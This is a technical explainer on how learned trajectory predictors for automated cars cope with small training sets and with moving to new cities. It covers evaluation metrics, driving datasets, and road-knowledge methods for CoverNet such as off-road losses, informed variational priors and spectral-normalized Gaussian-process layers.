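# How learned driving models cope with little training data and with new cities

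## Motion prediction, small training sets and the change of city

An automated car has to predict what the people around it will do, usually with a chain of programs. Perception software turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into a list of nearby road users. A motion predictor estimates where each will go over the next several seconds, and a planner chooses the car's path. Neural networks trained on recorded traffic have replaced most hand-written methods for perception and prediction, and they are increasingly used in planning too.

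Such a network learns everything from its recordings, and there may be too few of them because collecting and labelling traffic data is expensive. Researchers imitate this shortage, called the low-data regime, by training on a small share of a dataset, sometimes as little as 1%. The recordings may also come from a different city than the one where the model will be used. For example, a company that has driven for years in Boston may want to open in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. Boston is then the source city and Singapore the target city. Using the Boston model in Singapore without further training or adjustment is called zero-shot transfer.

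### What a predictor takes in and gives out

*Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), sorts the possible inputs into past tracks, raw sensor data and high-definition maps. A typical predictor combines a map with the tracks of the road user in question and its neighbours. Each track is a series of positions, often with speed and heading. The neighbours matter because a driver who has just been cut off by another car will probably brake. The map shows the lanes, crossings and road edges within roughly 50 to 100 metres.

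A motion prediction model outputs several possible paths, each with a probability, because a single path can't represent the different choices a driver might make. A car in a lane marked for both straight on and left may do either, and the average of the two is a path that almost no driver takes. In the Waymo benchmark that *MotionLM* (2023) uses, a model receives one second of movement and must return six paths for the next eight seconds, each with a probability.

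*Informed Spectral Normalized Gaussian Processes for Trajectory Prediction* (Schlauch, Wirth and Klein, 2024) uses CoverNet as its base model. CoverNet treats prediction as classification over a fixed set of several hundred candidate paths, whereas some other predictors generate paths freely. It takes a bird's-eye picture of the scene and the target vehicle's current state, and assigns a probability to each candidate.

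Nobody has to label the correct predictions for training, because the recording already contains what the road user did next. Getting accurate tracks and maps is the expensive part.

### Planners, and two ways to test them

A planner produces the path that the car will follow. In the simulator described in *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), the planner receives the predicted paths of other road users and returns a path for the car, which a controller converts into motion the vehicle can physically perform. An end-to-end planner instead goes directly from camera images or other sensor input to the car's path. Many learned planners are trained by behaviour cloning, in which a policy learns to copy recorded human driving.

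Open-loop testing compares the planner's path with the one a human drove. The simulated car follows the recording whatever the planner proposes. In closed-loop testing the car follows the planner, so a small error at one moment changes the situation at the next. A planner that drifts slightly to the right soon reaches positions that no human driver in the training data occupied, and its errors can then grow. Open-loop testing does not reveal this problem, and it also penalises safe paths for differing from the human's.

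Karnchanachari and colleagues score closed-loop runs on collisions, progress, speed limits and comfort, among other things. Some of the scores are multipliers, so a planner that leaves the drivable area gets zero for the whole scenario. Other vehicles in the simulation can react to the planner's car, but pedestrians and cyclists only replay their recorded movements.

Researchers mostly test motion predictors in open loop. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, an overview by researchers at the University of Toronto, NVIDIA and elsewhere, argues that such benchmarks supply cleaned-up tracks and do not account for what the planner does with the predictions. Reducing prediction error by ten centimetres therefore does not necessarily make the car safer.

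### Scoring a prediction

Suppose a predictor offers five possible paths for a car approaching a junction, and the car then turns left. The table gives invented distances, in metres, between each path and the car's true position after two, four and six seconds.

| Predicted path | Probability | 2 s | 4 s | 6 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.40 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Left turn | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
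| Straight on, braking | 0.15 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Right turn | 0.12 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 15.0 | 8.0 |
| Slow left turn | 0.08 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The minimum average displacement error, minADE_k, takes the k most probable paths and reports the average distance of the best one. With k = 1 only the top path counts, so minADE_1 is 5.0 metres. With k = 5 the left turn counts as well, and minADE_5 is 1.0 metre. The final displacement error, minFDE_k, looks only at the last moment; minFDE_1 here is 10.0 metres. Waymo, the robotaxi company, defines the averaged version for its own prediction challenge in a form equivalent to

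minADE_k = min over i ≤ k of (1/T) Σ |s(t) − s_i(t)|,

where s(t) is the true position at step t, s_i(t) the position on predicted path i, and T the number of steps.

The error falls from 5.0 metres to 1.0 metre because the predictor ranked an accurate path second. A model can therefore have a good minADE_5 and a poor minADE_1, which is a problem for a planner that relies on the top path. When there are hundreds of candidate paths, minADE_5 also depends on the ranking, since a good path in sixth place does not count.

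Other scores use the probabilities directly. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If the left turn is the true outcome, the NLL is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. If the model had given it 1%, the NLL would be 4.61, so the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The rank of the correct path is its place in the ordering, here two. Schlauch and colleagues report both scores because a fixed set of candidate paths seldom contains the exact true path, so some distance error remains even when the model makes the best possible choice. NLL and rank are computed on the nearest candidate, which excludes this error.

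A hybrid metric called brier-minFDE adds a penalty of (1 − p)² to the final distance of the best path, where p is that path's probability. If the best path ends 1.5 metres from the true endpoint and has a probability of 0.25, the score is 1.5 + 0.75², or about 2.06. The miss rate is the share of cases in which the best path ends too far from the true endpoint, commonly more than two metres away.

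Drivable-area compliance (DAC) is the share of predicted paths that stay on the drivable surface. If the right turn in the table cuts across a pavement, four of the five paths comply and DAC is 80%. DAC checks only whether paths are plausible. A predictor that predicts every car will go straight down its lane can score close to 100% and miss every turn.

Calibration is measured over many predictions. If a model is well calibrated, road users should take about 70% of the paths to which it gives a probability of 70%. If they take only half of them, the model is overconfident, and a planner that uses those probabilities to weigh risks will take too much risk.

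### The recordings

Four public datasets supply most of the evidence on small samples and new cities.

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) released 1,000 annotated scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. At 5.5 hours, the dataset is tiny by later standards, but it includes both right-hand and left-hand traffic. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) has 250,000 prediction scenarios of 11 seconds each from Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and Washington, D.C. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which covers more than 570 hours in six US cities, with scenes chosen for merges, turns and other encounters between road users. nuPlan, from Karnchanachari and colleagues, contains 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas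 and Singapore and is meant primarily for planning and secondarily for prediction.

The data for each city in these datasets cover only part of its driving. In nuScenes, "Boston" means the Seaport and South Boston, and "Singapore" means three districts. Its makers also hand-picked interesting scenes, so the mix of events differs from that of an ordinary drive.

All four include maps, which Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025), in *nuScenes Revisited*, call essential for prediction and planning. In the mapping process they describe, a sensor car drives each road at least twice, preferably off-peak, never in rain and at no more than 40 km/h, and human annotators then mark up the result. A company can therefore map a new city well before it has much traffic data from there.

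### Too few samples, or samples from elsewhere

A shortage of training data and a change of city both raise test error, so they are easy to confuse, but they have different causes and mostly different remedies.

The nuScenes training set in Schlauch and colleagues' experiments has 32,186 samples, so 1% of it is about 320. In *UniTraj*, a framework that brings several datasets into one format, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) classified between 54% and 68% of paths as straight, depending on the dataset, and found very few U-turns. At those rates, about 170 to 220 of the 320 samples would show a car going straight, and unusual manoeuvres might not appear at all. But the samples still come from the streets where the model will drive, so collecting more of them would solve the problem.

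More of the same does not cure a change of city. A million further Boston samples would sharpen a model's picture of Boston and teach it nothing about how a Singapore driver enters a roundabout on the left. *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation* (2021) gives a loose version of the standard theoretical bound:

error in target ≤ error in source + distance between the two + C,

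where C is a constant that covers matters such as the complexity of the model. Extra source data can lower the first term on the right. It leaves the distance between the cities where it was. Since this is an upper bound, a large distance permits a large error without guaranteeing one.

A small training set and a change of city can occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The nuScenes training set has 19,629 samples from Boston and 12,557 from Singapore. A model trained on the Singapore data may do badly in Boston because of the change of city, its smaller training set, or both. Feng and colleagues removed this ambiguity in their cross-city test by drawing 10,000 samples from each city. Even complete motion prediction datasets are small compared with those in other fields. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* reports a few hundred thousand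 sequences in each of the leading ones, compared with 303 million images in one large vision dataset.

### What changes between cities, and what changes only between datasets

Some differences between cities are physical, such as the side of the road people drive on, the shape of junctions, lane markings, typical speeds and traffic density. The mix of vehicles also varies. Wilson and colleagues warn against relying on data from wintertime Detroit to detect objects in Miami, where motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as common. Local customs differ too. Karnchanachari and colleagues mention double parking in Boston, crowded pick-up points outside Las Vegas casinos and a local order of precedence for left turns in Pittsburgh.

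Local driving customs are probably harder for a predictor than unfamiliar junctions, which at least look unfamiliar and are described by the map. The lanes, signals and recent tracks at a Pittsburgh junction could all match those at a junction in Boston, yet in Pittsburgh the car waiting to turn left goes first. The input doesn't show this difference, so the predictor can learn it only from local traffic data.

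Driving datasets also differ in ways unrelated to the cities they cover. Argoverse 2 provides five seconds of past movement, while the Waymo dataset provides one. Map points are about a metre apart in nuScenes and half a metre apart in the Waymo data. Human annotators labelled the objects in nuScenes, whereas Waymo used automatic offline software that can correct earlier frames using later ones. A drop in accuracy when a model is moved from one dataset to another therefore reflects these differences as well as the change of city.

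Feng and colleagues converted the datasets to common units, a common map spacing and a common length of history. They suspected that differences in labelling noise remained, so they tested the change of city within nuPlan alone. nuScenes offers similar protection, because the same model of car with the same sensor layout recorded both of its cities. A comparison between Boston and Singapore still cannot isolate one cause, because the driving side, roads, vehicles and driving habits all change at once.

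### Two measures of transfer loss

In this example, which uses invented errors, two predictors, A and B, are trained in Boston and tested in Singapore. A third predictor has the same design as A but is trained on an equally large sample from Singapore, and its error there is 1.4 metres.

| Predictor | Error in Boston | Error in Singapore | Rise over its own home error | Excess over the Singapore-trained model |
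|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

A is more accurate than B in Singapore, so it compares better with the model trained there and is the better choice for that city. B looks more robust when each model is compared with its own error in Boston, since B's error rises half as much as A's, but this mostly reflects how poor B already was in Boston.

The home comparison also fails to account for differences in difficulty between cities. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of models moved between hospitals, regions and other settings, illustrates this problem with photographs of wheat. Wheat heads are harder to count where the crop grows densely, so a model's error may rise in a new region even if the move itself did no harm. The same applies to traffic. In the example, a model of A's design has an error of 1.0 metre when trained and tested in Boston and 1.4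 metres when trained and tested in Singapore. Singapore is therefore 0.4 metres harder for this design, and only the remaining 0.2 metres of A's rise comes from training in the wrong city. If the target city were easier than the source, the home comparison would understate the loss caused by the move and could hide it altogether.

Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) define transfer loss in *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification*. They worked on product reviews, but the definition applies directly here. The transfer loss, e(S,T) − e_b(T,T), is the error of a model trained on source S and tested on target T, minus the error of a baseline trained and tested on T. When targets differ greatly in difficulty, they prefer the ratio of the two errors, which for A is 1.6/1.4, or about 1.14.

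This reference is the better one, but it requires a large training sample from the target city, which a company entering that city lacks. *WILDS* did not achieve a full version of it for any of its datasets and, where possible, trained on a mixture of source and target data instead. Too small a sample would make the reference misleading, because if the Singapore-trained model had far fewer samples than A, its error would be higher and A's transfer loss would look smaller than it is.

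The choice of reference also determines how effective a remedy appears. If an adjustment lowers A's error in Singapore from 1.6 to 1.5 metres, it recovers half of the loss relative to the Singapore-trained model, but only a sixth of the rise over A's error in Boston. A claim that a method "closes half the gap" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reference is given.

### Prior, posterior and epistemic uncertainty

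Ordinary training leaves a network with one value for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. A Bayesian approach keeps a probability distribution over possible values. This distribution is called the prior before training on the traffic data and the posterior afterwards. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of the data given the parameters.

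The effect can be seen with a single parameter, such as the share of cars that turn left at a certain kind of junction. Suppose the prior estimate, based on earlier knowledge, is 20%, held about as firmly as if one had watched ten cars and seen two turn left. If three of the next four cars turn left, the observed share is 75%, but the posterior mean is (2 + 3)/(10 + 4), or about 36%, so the estimate moves only part of the way toward the data. If 300 of 400 cars turn left instead, the posterior mean is 302/410, or about 74%, and the prior hardly matters.

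An informative prior, one that encodes real knowledge, therefore helps most when data are scarce, but it can also do harm. If the 20% had come from a city with different habits, it would have kept the estimate too low when there was too little local data to correct it. Schlauch and colleagues value priors because data can correct them. Drivers mostly respect speed limits, for example, but a predictor that treated speeding as impossible would be dangerous.

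After four observed cars, the share of left turns is still uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way (one standard deviation). After 400 cars, this shrinks to about 2 percentage points. This uncertainty is called epistemic because it comes from a lack of data. What the next car will do stays uncertain however many cars one has observed, because about a quarter of them do not turn left.

A change of city should raise epistemic uncertainty again. Data on four hundred cars in Boston provide little information about an unfamiliar junction in Singapore, so a good predictor would spread its probabilities more widely there. An ordinary neural network often fails to do this and can be as confident on unfamiliar input as on familiar input. The most useful prior for such a move would hold in both cities, and the most obvious candidate is that cars mostly stay on the road.

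## Teaching a predictor the drivable area before it sees traffic

A road map costs far less than recorded traffic and shows where cars can drive, but an ordinary predictor still has to learn from examples that cars mostly stay in those areas. Researchers have tried three ways of building this knowledge into a predictor called CoverNet: an extra penalty during training, preliminary training on road labels, and an informative prior.

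### Choosing among 415 paths

A car can follow only a limited number of distinct paths in six seconds, so a fixed list of candidates can cover nearly all of them. *CoverNet* (Phan-Minh, Grigore and colleagues, 2019) samples 20,000 recorded paths and looks for a small subset such that every sampled path stays within a set tolerance of some path in the subset at every moment. Finding the smallest such subset is computationally hard, so the procedure repeatedly adds the path that covers the most of those still uncovered. On nuScenes, a tolerance of 2 metres gives 2,206 candidates, 4 metres gives 415 and 8 metres gives 64. Every car gets the same list, starting from its own position and heading.

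In the network's bird's-eye picture, fading colours mark where each road user has just been. The network also receives the car's speed, acceleration and rate of turn. It gives each candidate k a raw score x_k, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(x_k) / Σ_j exp(x_j).

During training, the candidate closest on average to the car's actual path counts as the correct answer, and the loss is that candidate's negative log-likelihood.

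A fixed list of paths guarantees variety, whereas networks that generate several paths freely can produce near-copies of one. The drawback is a mediocre first guess. CoverNet's 415-path model had a minADE_1 of 5.07 metres on nuScenes, while assuming that every car keeps its current speed and direction gave 4.61. CoverNet is much better at supplying alternatives, since the constant-velocity rule produces only one path. The best of CoverNet's five most probable paths was 2.31 metres off on average.

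### Hard limits and soft rules

Phan-Minh and colleagues also built a version whose candidate paths depend on the car's current motion. A simple model of steering and acceleration generates them, so the car could physically follow every path in the list. With 357 of these candidates, minADE_1 was 3.90 metres, compared with 4.74 metres for 844 fixed candidates at the same 3-metre tolerance.

This is a hard constraint, because the model cannot predict an impossible path, whatever data it is trained on. *Injecting Knowledge in Data-driven Vehicle Trajectory Predictors* (Bahari, Nejjar and Alahi, 2021) imposes such a constraint differently. A network proposes a path, and a controller then finds a close match that respects limits on steering and acceleration. *TPK* (2025) builds the laws of motion into layers of the network, including a layer for pedestrians.

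Banning every prediction that leaves the drivable area would rule out some correct ones, because cars turn into private driveways and maps contain mistakes. *Knowledge-Informed Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction at Signalized Intersections for Infrastructure-to-Everything* (2025) uses a penalty for leaving the map that is meant not to apply to departures caused by map errors or by the way vehicles move. A ban would cause a further problem in CoverNet, which chooses from 415 coarse candidates. When a car drives close to the kerb, the nearest candidate may cut across the pavement, and the ban would then rule out the correct answer.

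All three methods make off-road paths less probable without excluding them. The nuScenes tests are a poor trial of this flexibility because most real cases of vehicles leaving the road are missing from the data. Phan-Minh and colleagues removed vehicles that leave the annotated map, and later work reused their data split. Some other predictors describe paths in coordinates that follow the road, which changes the input rather than the training.

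### An extra loss, or a head start

Boulton, Grigore and Wolff (2020), in *Motion Prediction using Trajectory Sets and Self-Driving Domain Knowledge*, gave every candidate a label r_k, equal to 1 if the whole path lies in the drivable area and 0 otherwise. Their off-road loss is

Ω = −Σ_k [r_k log σ(x_k) + (1 − r_k) log(1 − σ(x_k))],

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns each score into a separate probability that the candidate is on the road. (The published formula omits the minus sign.) The network then minimises the ordinary loss plus λΩ, with λ setting the weight of the road rule.

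One set of scores can satisfy both losses. Suppose three candidates score 4, 2 and −3. The first two stay on the road and the third does not, and the driver took the first. Converted separately, the scores give on-road probabilities of 98%, 88% and 5%, which fit the labels well. Softmax gives the same three paths 88%, 12% and 0.1%, so the path the driver took also gets most of the probability. But Ω rewards a high score for every on-road candidate, including perhaps hundreds that the driver did not take, and this can make it harder to pick out the one the driver took. Bahari and colleagues argue that such penalties make training harder, and point to an earlier off-road loss that kept more paths on the road but increased the distance error.

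Boulton and colleagues tested their loss on the first Argoverse dataset, which has 205,942 training scenarios from Pittsburgh and Miami. It improved drivable-area compliance at every training-set size they tried. Off-road losses have since spread to predictors without a fixed list of trajectories, such as those in *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024). *Hybrid Machine Learning Model with a Constrained Action Space for Trajectory Prediction* (2025) combines an off-road loss with a conventional motion model in a single predictor. In *Integration Matters* (2026), which predicts whole traffic scenes, the loss is how far a vehicle's furthest corner extends outside the drivable area.

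Because the labels r_k come from the map, a network can also learn them before it learns from any recorded path. Boulton and colleagues pretrained CoverNet this way, training it on Ω alone and then starting ordinary training from the resulting weights. They report a significant gain on small samples, but show it only as a plot.

In later experiments, Schlauch and colleagues (2024) found that pretraining helped only with enough training data. On nuScenes, it reduced minADE_1 from 5.40 to 5.08 metres when they trained on 30% of the data (about 9,700 samples), but raised it from 5.89 to 6.09 metres at 10% and from 6.23 to 7.52 metres at 3%. On the larger Argoverse 2 dataset, pretraining still helped slightly at 5% (about 8,100 samples) and made almost no difference at 3% (about 4,800). The turning point was thus around 5,000 samples in both datasets, though that is a very different percentage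 of each.

When trained on 3% of nuScenes, the pretrained model kept 98% of its paths on the road, so it had retained what it learned from the map. It had too few examples to learn which on-road path a driver would choose, and its starting weights seem to have made this harder. With plenty of data, pretraining has the opposite weakness. Ordinary training can overwrite what the network learned from the map, since nothing marks the weights that matter for it.

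### A prior over the weights

Schlauch, Klein and Wirth (2022), in *Informed Priors for Knowledge Integration in Trajectory Prediction*, wanted the road knowledge to keep acting throughout training. They borrowed a technique from continual learning, in which one model learns a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. Here the first task is the road and the second is traffic. The resulting model, GVCL-CoverNet, takes its name from generalized variational continual learning. The method has four steps:

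1. For each vehicle in the recorded scenes, label all 415 candidates as on-road or off-road, using only the map and the vehicle's position and heading.
2. Train CoverNet on these labels, learning a normal distribution for every weight. Each weight starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which encodes no knowledge of roads.
3. Use the distributions from step 2 as the prior, and train on the paths that drivers took, with a penalty for departing from the prior.
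4. To make a prediction, draw seven sets of weights from the final distributions and average the seven results.

Exact Bayesian updating is intractable for a network of this size. The variational method approximates it by searching for the best distribution of a simple form, here a separate normal distribution for each weight. In step 3 the search maximises

E_{θ∼q}[log p(y | x, θ)] − β KL(q ‖ q_road).

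Here, q is the distribution being learned over the weights θ, q_road is the distribution from step 2, x denotes the scenes, and y denotes the candidates closest to the recorded paths. The first term is the log-probability of those candidates, averaged over weights drawn from q, so it rises as the model fits the observed traffic better.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when q equals q_road. For a single weight whose standard deviation stays at its prior value σ₀ while its mean moves from μ₀ to μ, it equals (μ − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²). Moving the mean by 0.1 gives a divergence of 2.0 if σ₀ is 0.05, but only 0.02 if σ₀ is 0.5. The road task leaves a small σ₀ on the weights it determines precisely, so changing them incurs a large penalty, while the other weights can adapt to traffic with little penalty. Pretraining carries over the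 means but has no equivalent of σ₀.

The factor β sets the strength of the penalty. At β = 1 the objective is the standard variational one. Loo, Swaroop and Turner explain in *Generalized Variational Continual Learning* (2020) that smaller values often work better, and that each distribution shrinks to a single value as β approaches zero. They used values from 0.05 to 0.2, and Schlauch and colleagues used 1/12. Loo and colleagues also describe a way to sharpen the prior, which would strengthen the road rule but keep it soft.

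The first term is a sum over the observations, as *EVCL* (2024) shows, so cutting the nuScenes training set to 10% makes it roughly ten times smaller but leaves the KL penalty unchanged. The prior should therefore count for more when data are scarce, as in the earlier example of the left-turning cars.

A known weakness of this approach is that variational training tends to switch off parts of a network that the current task does not need. Loo and colleagues found that these parts can stay off in later tasks, and reduced the problem by adding small task-specific layers. Schlauch and colleagues kept CoverNet's architecture unchanged, so learning the drivable area first may have left their model with less capacity for learning traffic.

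### Results with less traffic data

Schlauch and colleagues trained on 100%, 50% and 10% of the nuScenes observations and always tested on the same 9,041 samples. They included a variational model without the road prior, so the effect of the prior can be separated from that of the training method. The table gives minADE_1 in metres, averaged over three runs.

| Observations used | Plain CoverNet | Off-road loss | Pretrained | Variational, no road prior | Variational, road prior |
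|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.77 | 4.88 | 4.70 | 4.13 | 3.99 |
| 50% | 5.47 | 5.84 | 5.24 | 4.61 | 4.30 |
| 10% | 6.37 | 6.77 | 6.41 | 6.03 | 5.51 |

The road prior's share of the improvement grows as the training data shrink, as the theory predicts. With all the data, the model with the prior beats the plain one by 0.78 metres, of which 0.64 comes from switching to variational training and 0.14 from the prior. With 50% of the data, the prior contributes 0.31 of 1.17 metres, and with 10% it contributes 0.52 of 0.86, or about 60%. The 0.14 metres at full data is barely larger than the standard deviation between runs of the variational model without the prior (0.13 metres), but the 0.52 metres at 10% is much larger.

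Lengthening the candidate list has a similar effect, because it leaves fewer training examples per candidate. With 2,206 candidates instead of 415, the average fell from about 78 examples to 15, and the prior accounted for 0.31 metres of the 0.61-metre total gain even with the full training data.

Cutting the training data to 10% raises the plain model's error by 1.60 metres. Trained on the same 10%, the model with the road prior has an error 0.86 metres lower than the plain model's, which offsets a little over half of that rise. But its error is still 1.52 metres higher than with full data, almost as large a rise as the plain model's. Without the prior, the variational model's error rises by 1.90 metres. So most of the apparent recovery comes from a model that is more accurate at every data size, and the prior mainly keeps that model from degrading faster than the plain one.

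The prior improves the probabilities more clearly. At 10% of the data, variational training alone slightly worsened the NLL, from 4.46 for the plain model to 4.53, and reduced drivable-area compliance from 85% to 82%. These results contradict Schlauch and colleagues' own statement that the variational model improves on the plain one in every metric. Adding the prior lowered the NLL to 3.86 and raised compliance to 91%. The 0.67 drop in NLL means that the model gave the correct candidate about twice as much probability as it did without the prior, as a geometric mean over the test set.

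With 10% of the training data, the pretrained model kept 98% of its paths on the road, the highest compliance of any model, but it was no more accurate than the plain one. The off-road loss did worse than no road knowledge at every training set size. Tuning had already chosen the smallest available weight for this loss, λ = 0.01, whereas Boulton and colleagues had used 1. The comparison at 10% may be unfair to the off-road loss, because it needs both kinds of label for the same sample and so presumably had road labels for only a tenth of the scenes.

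All these errors are large in absolute terms. With 10% of the training data, the top path from every model in the table is less accurate than the constant-velocity rule, which needs no training and had an error of 4.61 metres on the same test samples. The best result in the table, 3.99 metres, is slightly worse than the 3.90 metres that Phan-Minh and colleagues got from physically tailored candidates. A predictor could use both physically tailored candidates and knowledge of the drivable area.

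### Matching the baseline with half the data

Schlauch and colleagues say their method is competitive with the ordinary model even with half as many observations, and Schlauch and Klein (2025) repeat the claim in *Leveraging Informative Priors for Robust and Data-Efficient Motion Prediction*. The distance errors support it, since their method's error is 4.30 metres with half the data and the ordinary model's is 4.77 metres with all of it. But the variational model without any road knowledge also has a lower error than that, 4.61 metres, with half the data, so on this measure the saving in data is not evidence for the prior.

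The case for the prior is stronger on the scores that use probabilities. The plain model has an NLL of 3.40 with all the data. With half the data, the variational model scores 3.53 without the prior and 3.20 with it, so only the version with the prior does at least as well as the plain model. The average rank of the correct candidate shows the same pattern, at 15.1 for the plain model, 16.5 for the variational model without the prior and 12.7 with it.

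A stricter test would compare the informed model trained on half the data with the uninformed variational model trained on all of it, since these differ only in the prior and the number of observations. In that comparison the informed model does slightly worse, with an error of 4.30 metres against 4.13 and an NLL of 3.20 against 3.14.

The plain model is also an unreliable baseline. Its error at full data had a standard deviation of 0.49 metres across the three runs. When Schlauch and colleagues retrained it on 10% of the data for their 2024 paper, its error was 5.89 metres, compared with 6.37 in the earlier paper. That difference is nearly as large as the effect of the prior at that data size, although the two papers may have used different subsets.

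### Longer training and extra road labels

The variational models trained for 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 20 for the others, and they store both a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. On 10% of nuScenes, training GVCL-CoverNet took about 120 hours on one graphics card, while the plain model took six. A successor based on Gaussian processes took eight.

Predictions also take more computation, because the model has to run seven times. Schlauch and colleagues tried running it once, using only the mean of each weight, and the error with the full training data rose from 3.99 to 4.55 metres. Averaging several predictions usually improves accuracy whatever the training method, so part of the gain shown in the table for variational training may come from the averaging. Comparing the variational models with seven separately trained copies of plain CoverNet would help show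 how much.

The reduced training sets were also larger than they sound, because Schlauch and colleagues cut only the recorded paths to 50% or 10% and always took road labels from all the scenes. In the 10% test, the informed model learned the road from about 32,000 scenes and driver behaviour from about 3,200. This imbalance is realistic, but the pictures in the road task also showed the surrounding traffic, and the network started from random weights. The informed model learned to interpret such pictures from ten times as many examples as the models without road labels, and some of the 0.52-metre gain may come from that extra training rather than from learning that cars stay on the road.

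## An uncertainty-aware predictor tested on 1% of the data and across cities

The variational version of CoverNet keeps a distribution for every weight and runs seven times per prediction. This takes 67 milliseconds per sample, compared with 5.6 for the plain model. In 2024, Schlauch and colleagues published a faster design that keeps a distribution only for the last layer's weights and runs once, in 7 milliseconds. They trained it on as little as 1% of the usual data and tested it in cities where it had not been trained, with and without the prior knowledge that cars mostly stay on the road.

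The design adds spectral normalization and a Gaussian process to CoverNet. Together they should make the predictor less certain in scenes unlike those in its training data.

### Feature collapse

CoverNet turns the picture of a scene into a list of numbers called features. Its last layer converts these features into a score for each candidate path. Training rewards features that help pick out the correct candidate, and the network can discard other information about the scene. Different scenes can therefore end up with almost the same features, a problem known as feature collapse. For example, a Singapore roundabout might get the features of an ordinary Boston junction, and the last layer would have no way to treat it as unfamiliar.

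An ordinary last layer can also be overconfident in unfamiliar scenes, because its confidence depends on how far the features lie from the boundary between candidates, not on how close they lie to any training example. If the features of an unfamiliar scene fall far from the boundary, the layer makes a very confident prediction.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, asked what a predictor should do if it must guard against the worst case on unfamiliar inputs. Their answer is a mixture:

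p(y | x) = P(familiar) × learned prediction + P(unfamiliar) × uniform guess.

If a scene is 80% likely to be familiar, a candidate path with a learned probability of 50% should get about 40%, and the 20% probability that the scene is unfamiliar should be split equally among all 415 candidates. To do this, a model needs some measure of how far the scene is from its training data. The road prior is a better fallback than a uniform guess, which is very pessimistic for traffic because many of the 415 paths leave the road.

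### Spectral normalization

The image network inside CoverNet, ResNet-50, consists of residual blocks. Each block adds a learned correction g to its input, so its output is h(x) = x + g(x). Suppose the corrections for two inputs never differ by more than α times the distance between the inputs, with α below 1. Then

(1 − α) |x − x′| ≤ |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ (1 + α) |x − x′|.

The lower bound prevents collapse by ensuring that different inputs produce different outputs. The upper bound keeps trivial differences between pictures from becoming large differences between features.

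Spectral normalization enforces the condition on g. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. After each training step, the method estimates this norm and scales the matrix down if the norm exceeds a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.95, a matrix with a norm of 1.9 would have all its weights halved.

The guarantee weakens with depth because the lower bounds of successive blocks multiply. For ten blocks with α = 0.5, the combined bound is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, so the network could still place two scenes very close together. The method also preserves only differences that are visible in the input, so it cannot reveal local customs such as who goes first at a left turn in Pittsburgh.

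### The Gaussian-process last layer

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It encodes the assumption that similar inputs have similar outputs, with a formula called a kernel setting how strongly two outputs are correlated. Liu and colleagues use

k(h, h′) = exp(−|h − h′|²/2),

where h and h′ are the features of two scenes. The correlation is 1 for identical features and 0.14 at a distance of 2.

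Before training, each score has a variance of 1. One exact observation at h′ would reduce the variance at h to 1 − k². This is 0.22 when h and h′ are 0.5 apart, but 0.98 when they are 2 apart, almost the same as with no observation. Uncertainty therefore increases with a scene's distance from the training data.

This uncertainty brings the predicted probabilities closer together. If the scores of two candidates differ by exactly 2, the better one has a probability of 88%. If the difference instead has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, averaging over its possible values lowers the probability to about 78%.

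An exact Gaussian process needs a matrix with an entry for every pair of training samples, which for nuScenes means about a billion entries. Random Fourier features avoid this. The method draws m random waves once and keeps them fixed, with m = 1,024 in Schlauch and colleagues' experiments:

φ_j(h) = √(2/m) cos(w_j · h + b_j).

The entries of w_j come from a normal distribution and b_j is uniform between 0 and 2π. The products of each wave's values at h and h′, summed over all the waves, approximate k(h, h′). This follows from the identity 2 cos A cos B = cos(A − B) + cos(A + B), where A and B are the arguments of the cosine at the two inputs. The cos(A + B) term averages to zero over the random shift b. The cos(A − B) term depends on the inputs only through h − h′, and its average over w is exp(−|h − h′|²/2), which is the kernel.

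The score of a candidate is now φ(h) · θ, where θ is a list of 1,024 trainable weights with a normal prior. This turns the Gaussian process into an ordinary linear layer on top of fixed random waves, and only the distribution of θ is left to find.

The Laplace approximation does this in two steps. Ordinary training first finds the best single value, θ*. The method then places a normal distribution around θ*, narrow in directions where the fit worsens quickly and wide where it hardly changes. For each candidate, the precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance) is

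P = I + Σ_i p_i (1 − p_i) φ_i φ_iᵀ,

where p_i is the candidate's predicted probability in training scene i and φ_i holds the wave values for that scene. Each scene adds certainty only in the direction of its own features. A scene unlike all the others points in a direction where P is still close to its starting value of 1, so its scores stay uncertain. One pass through the data at the end of training is enough to compute P.

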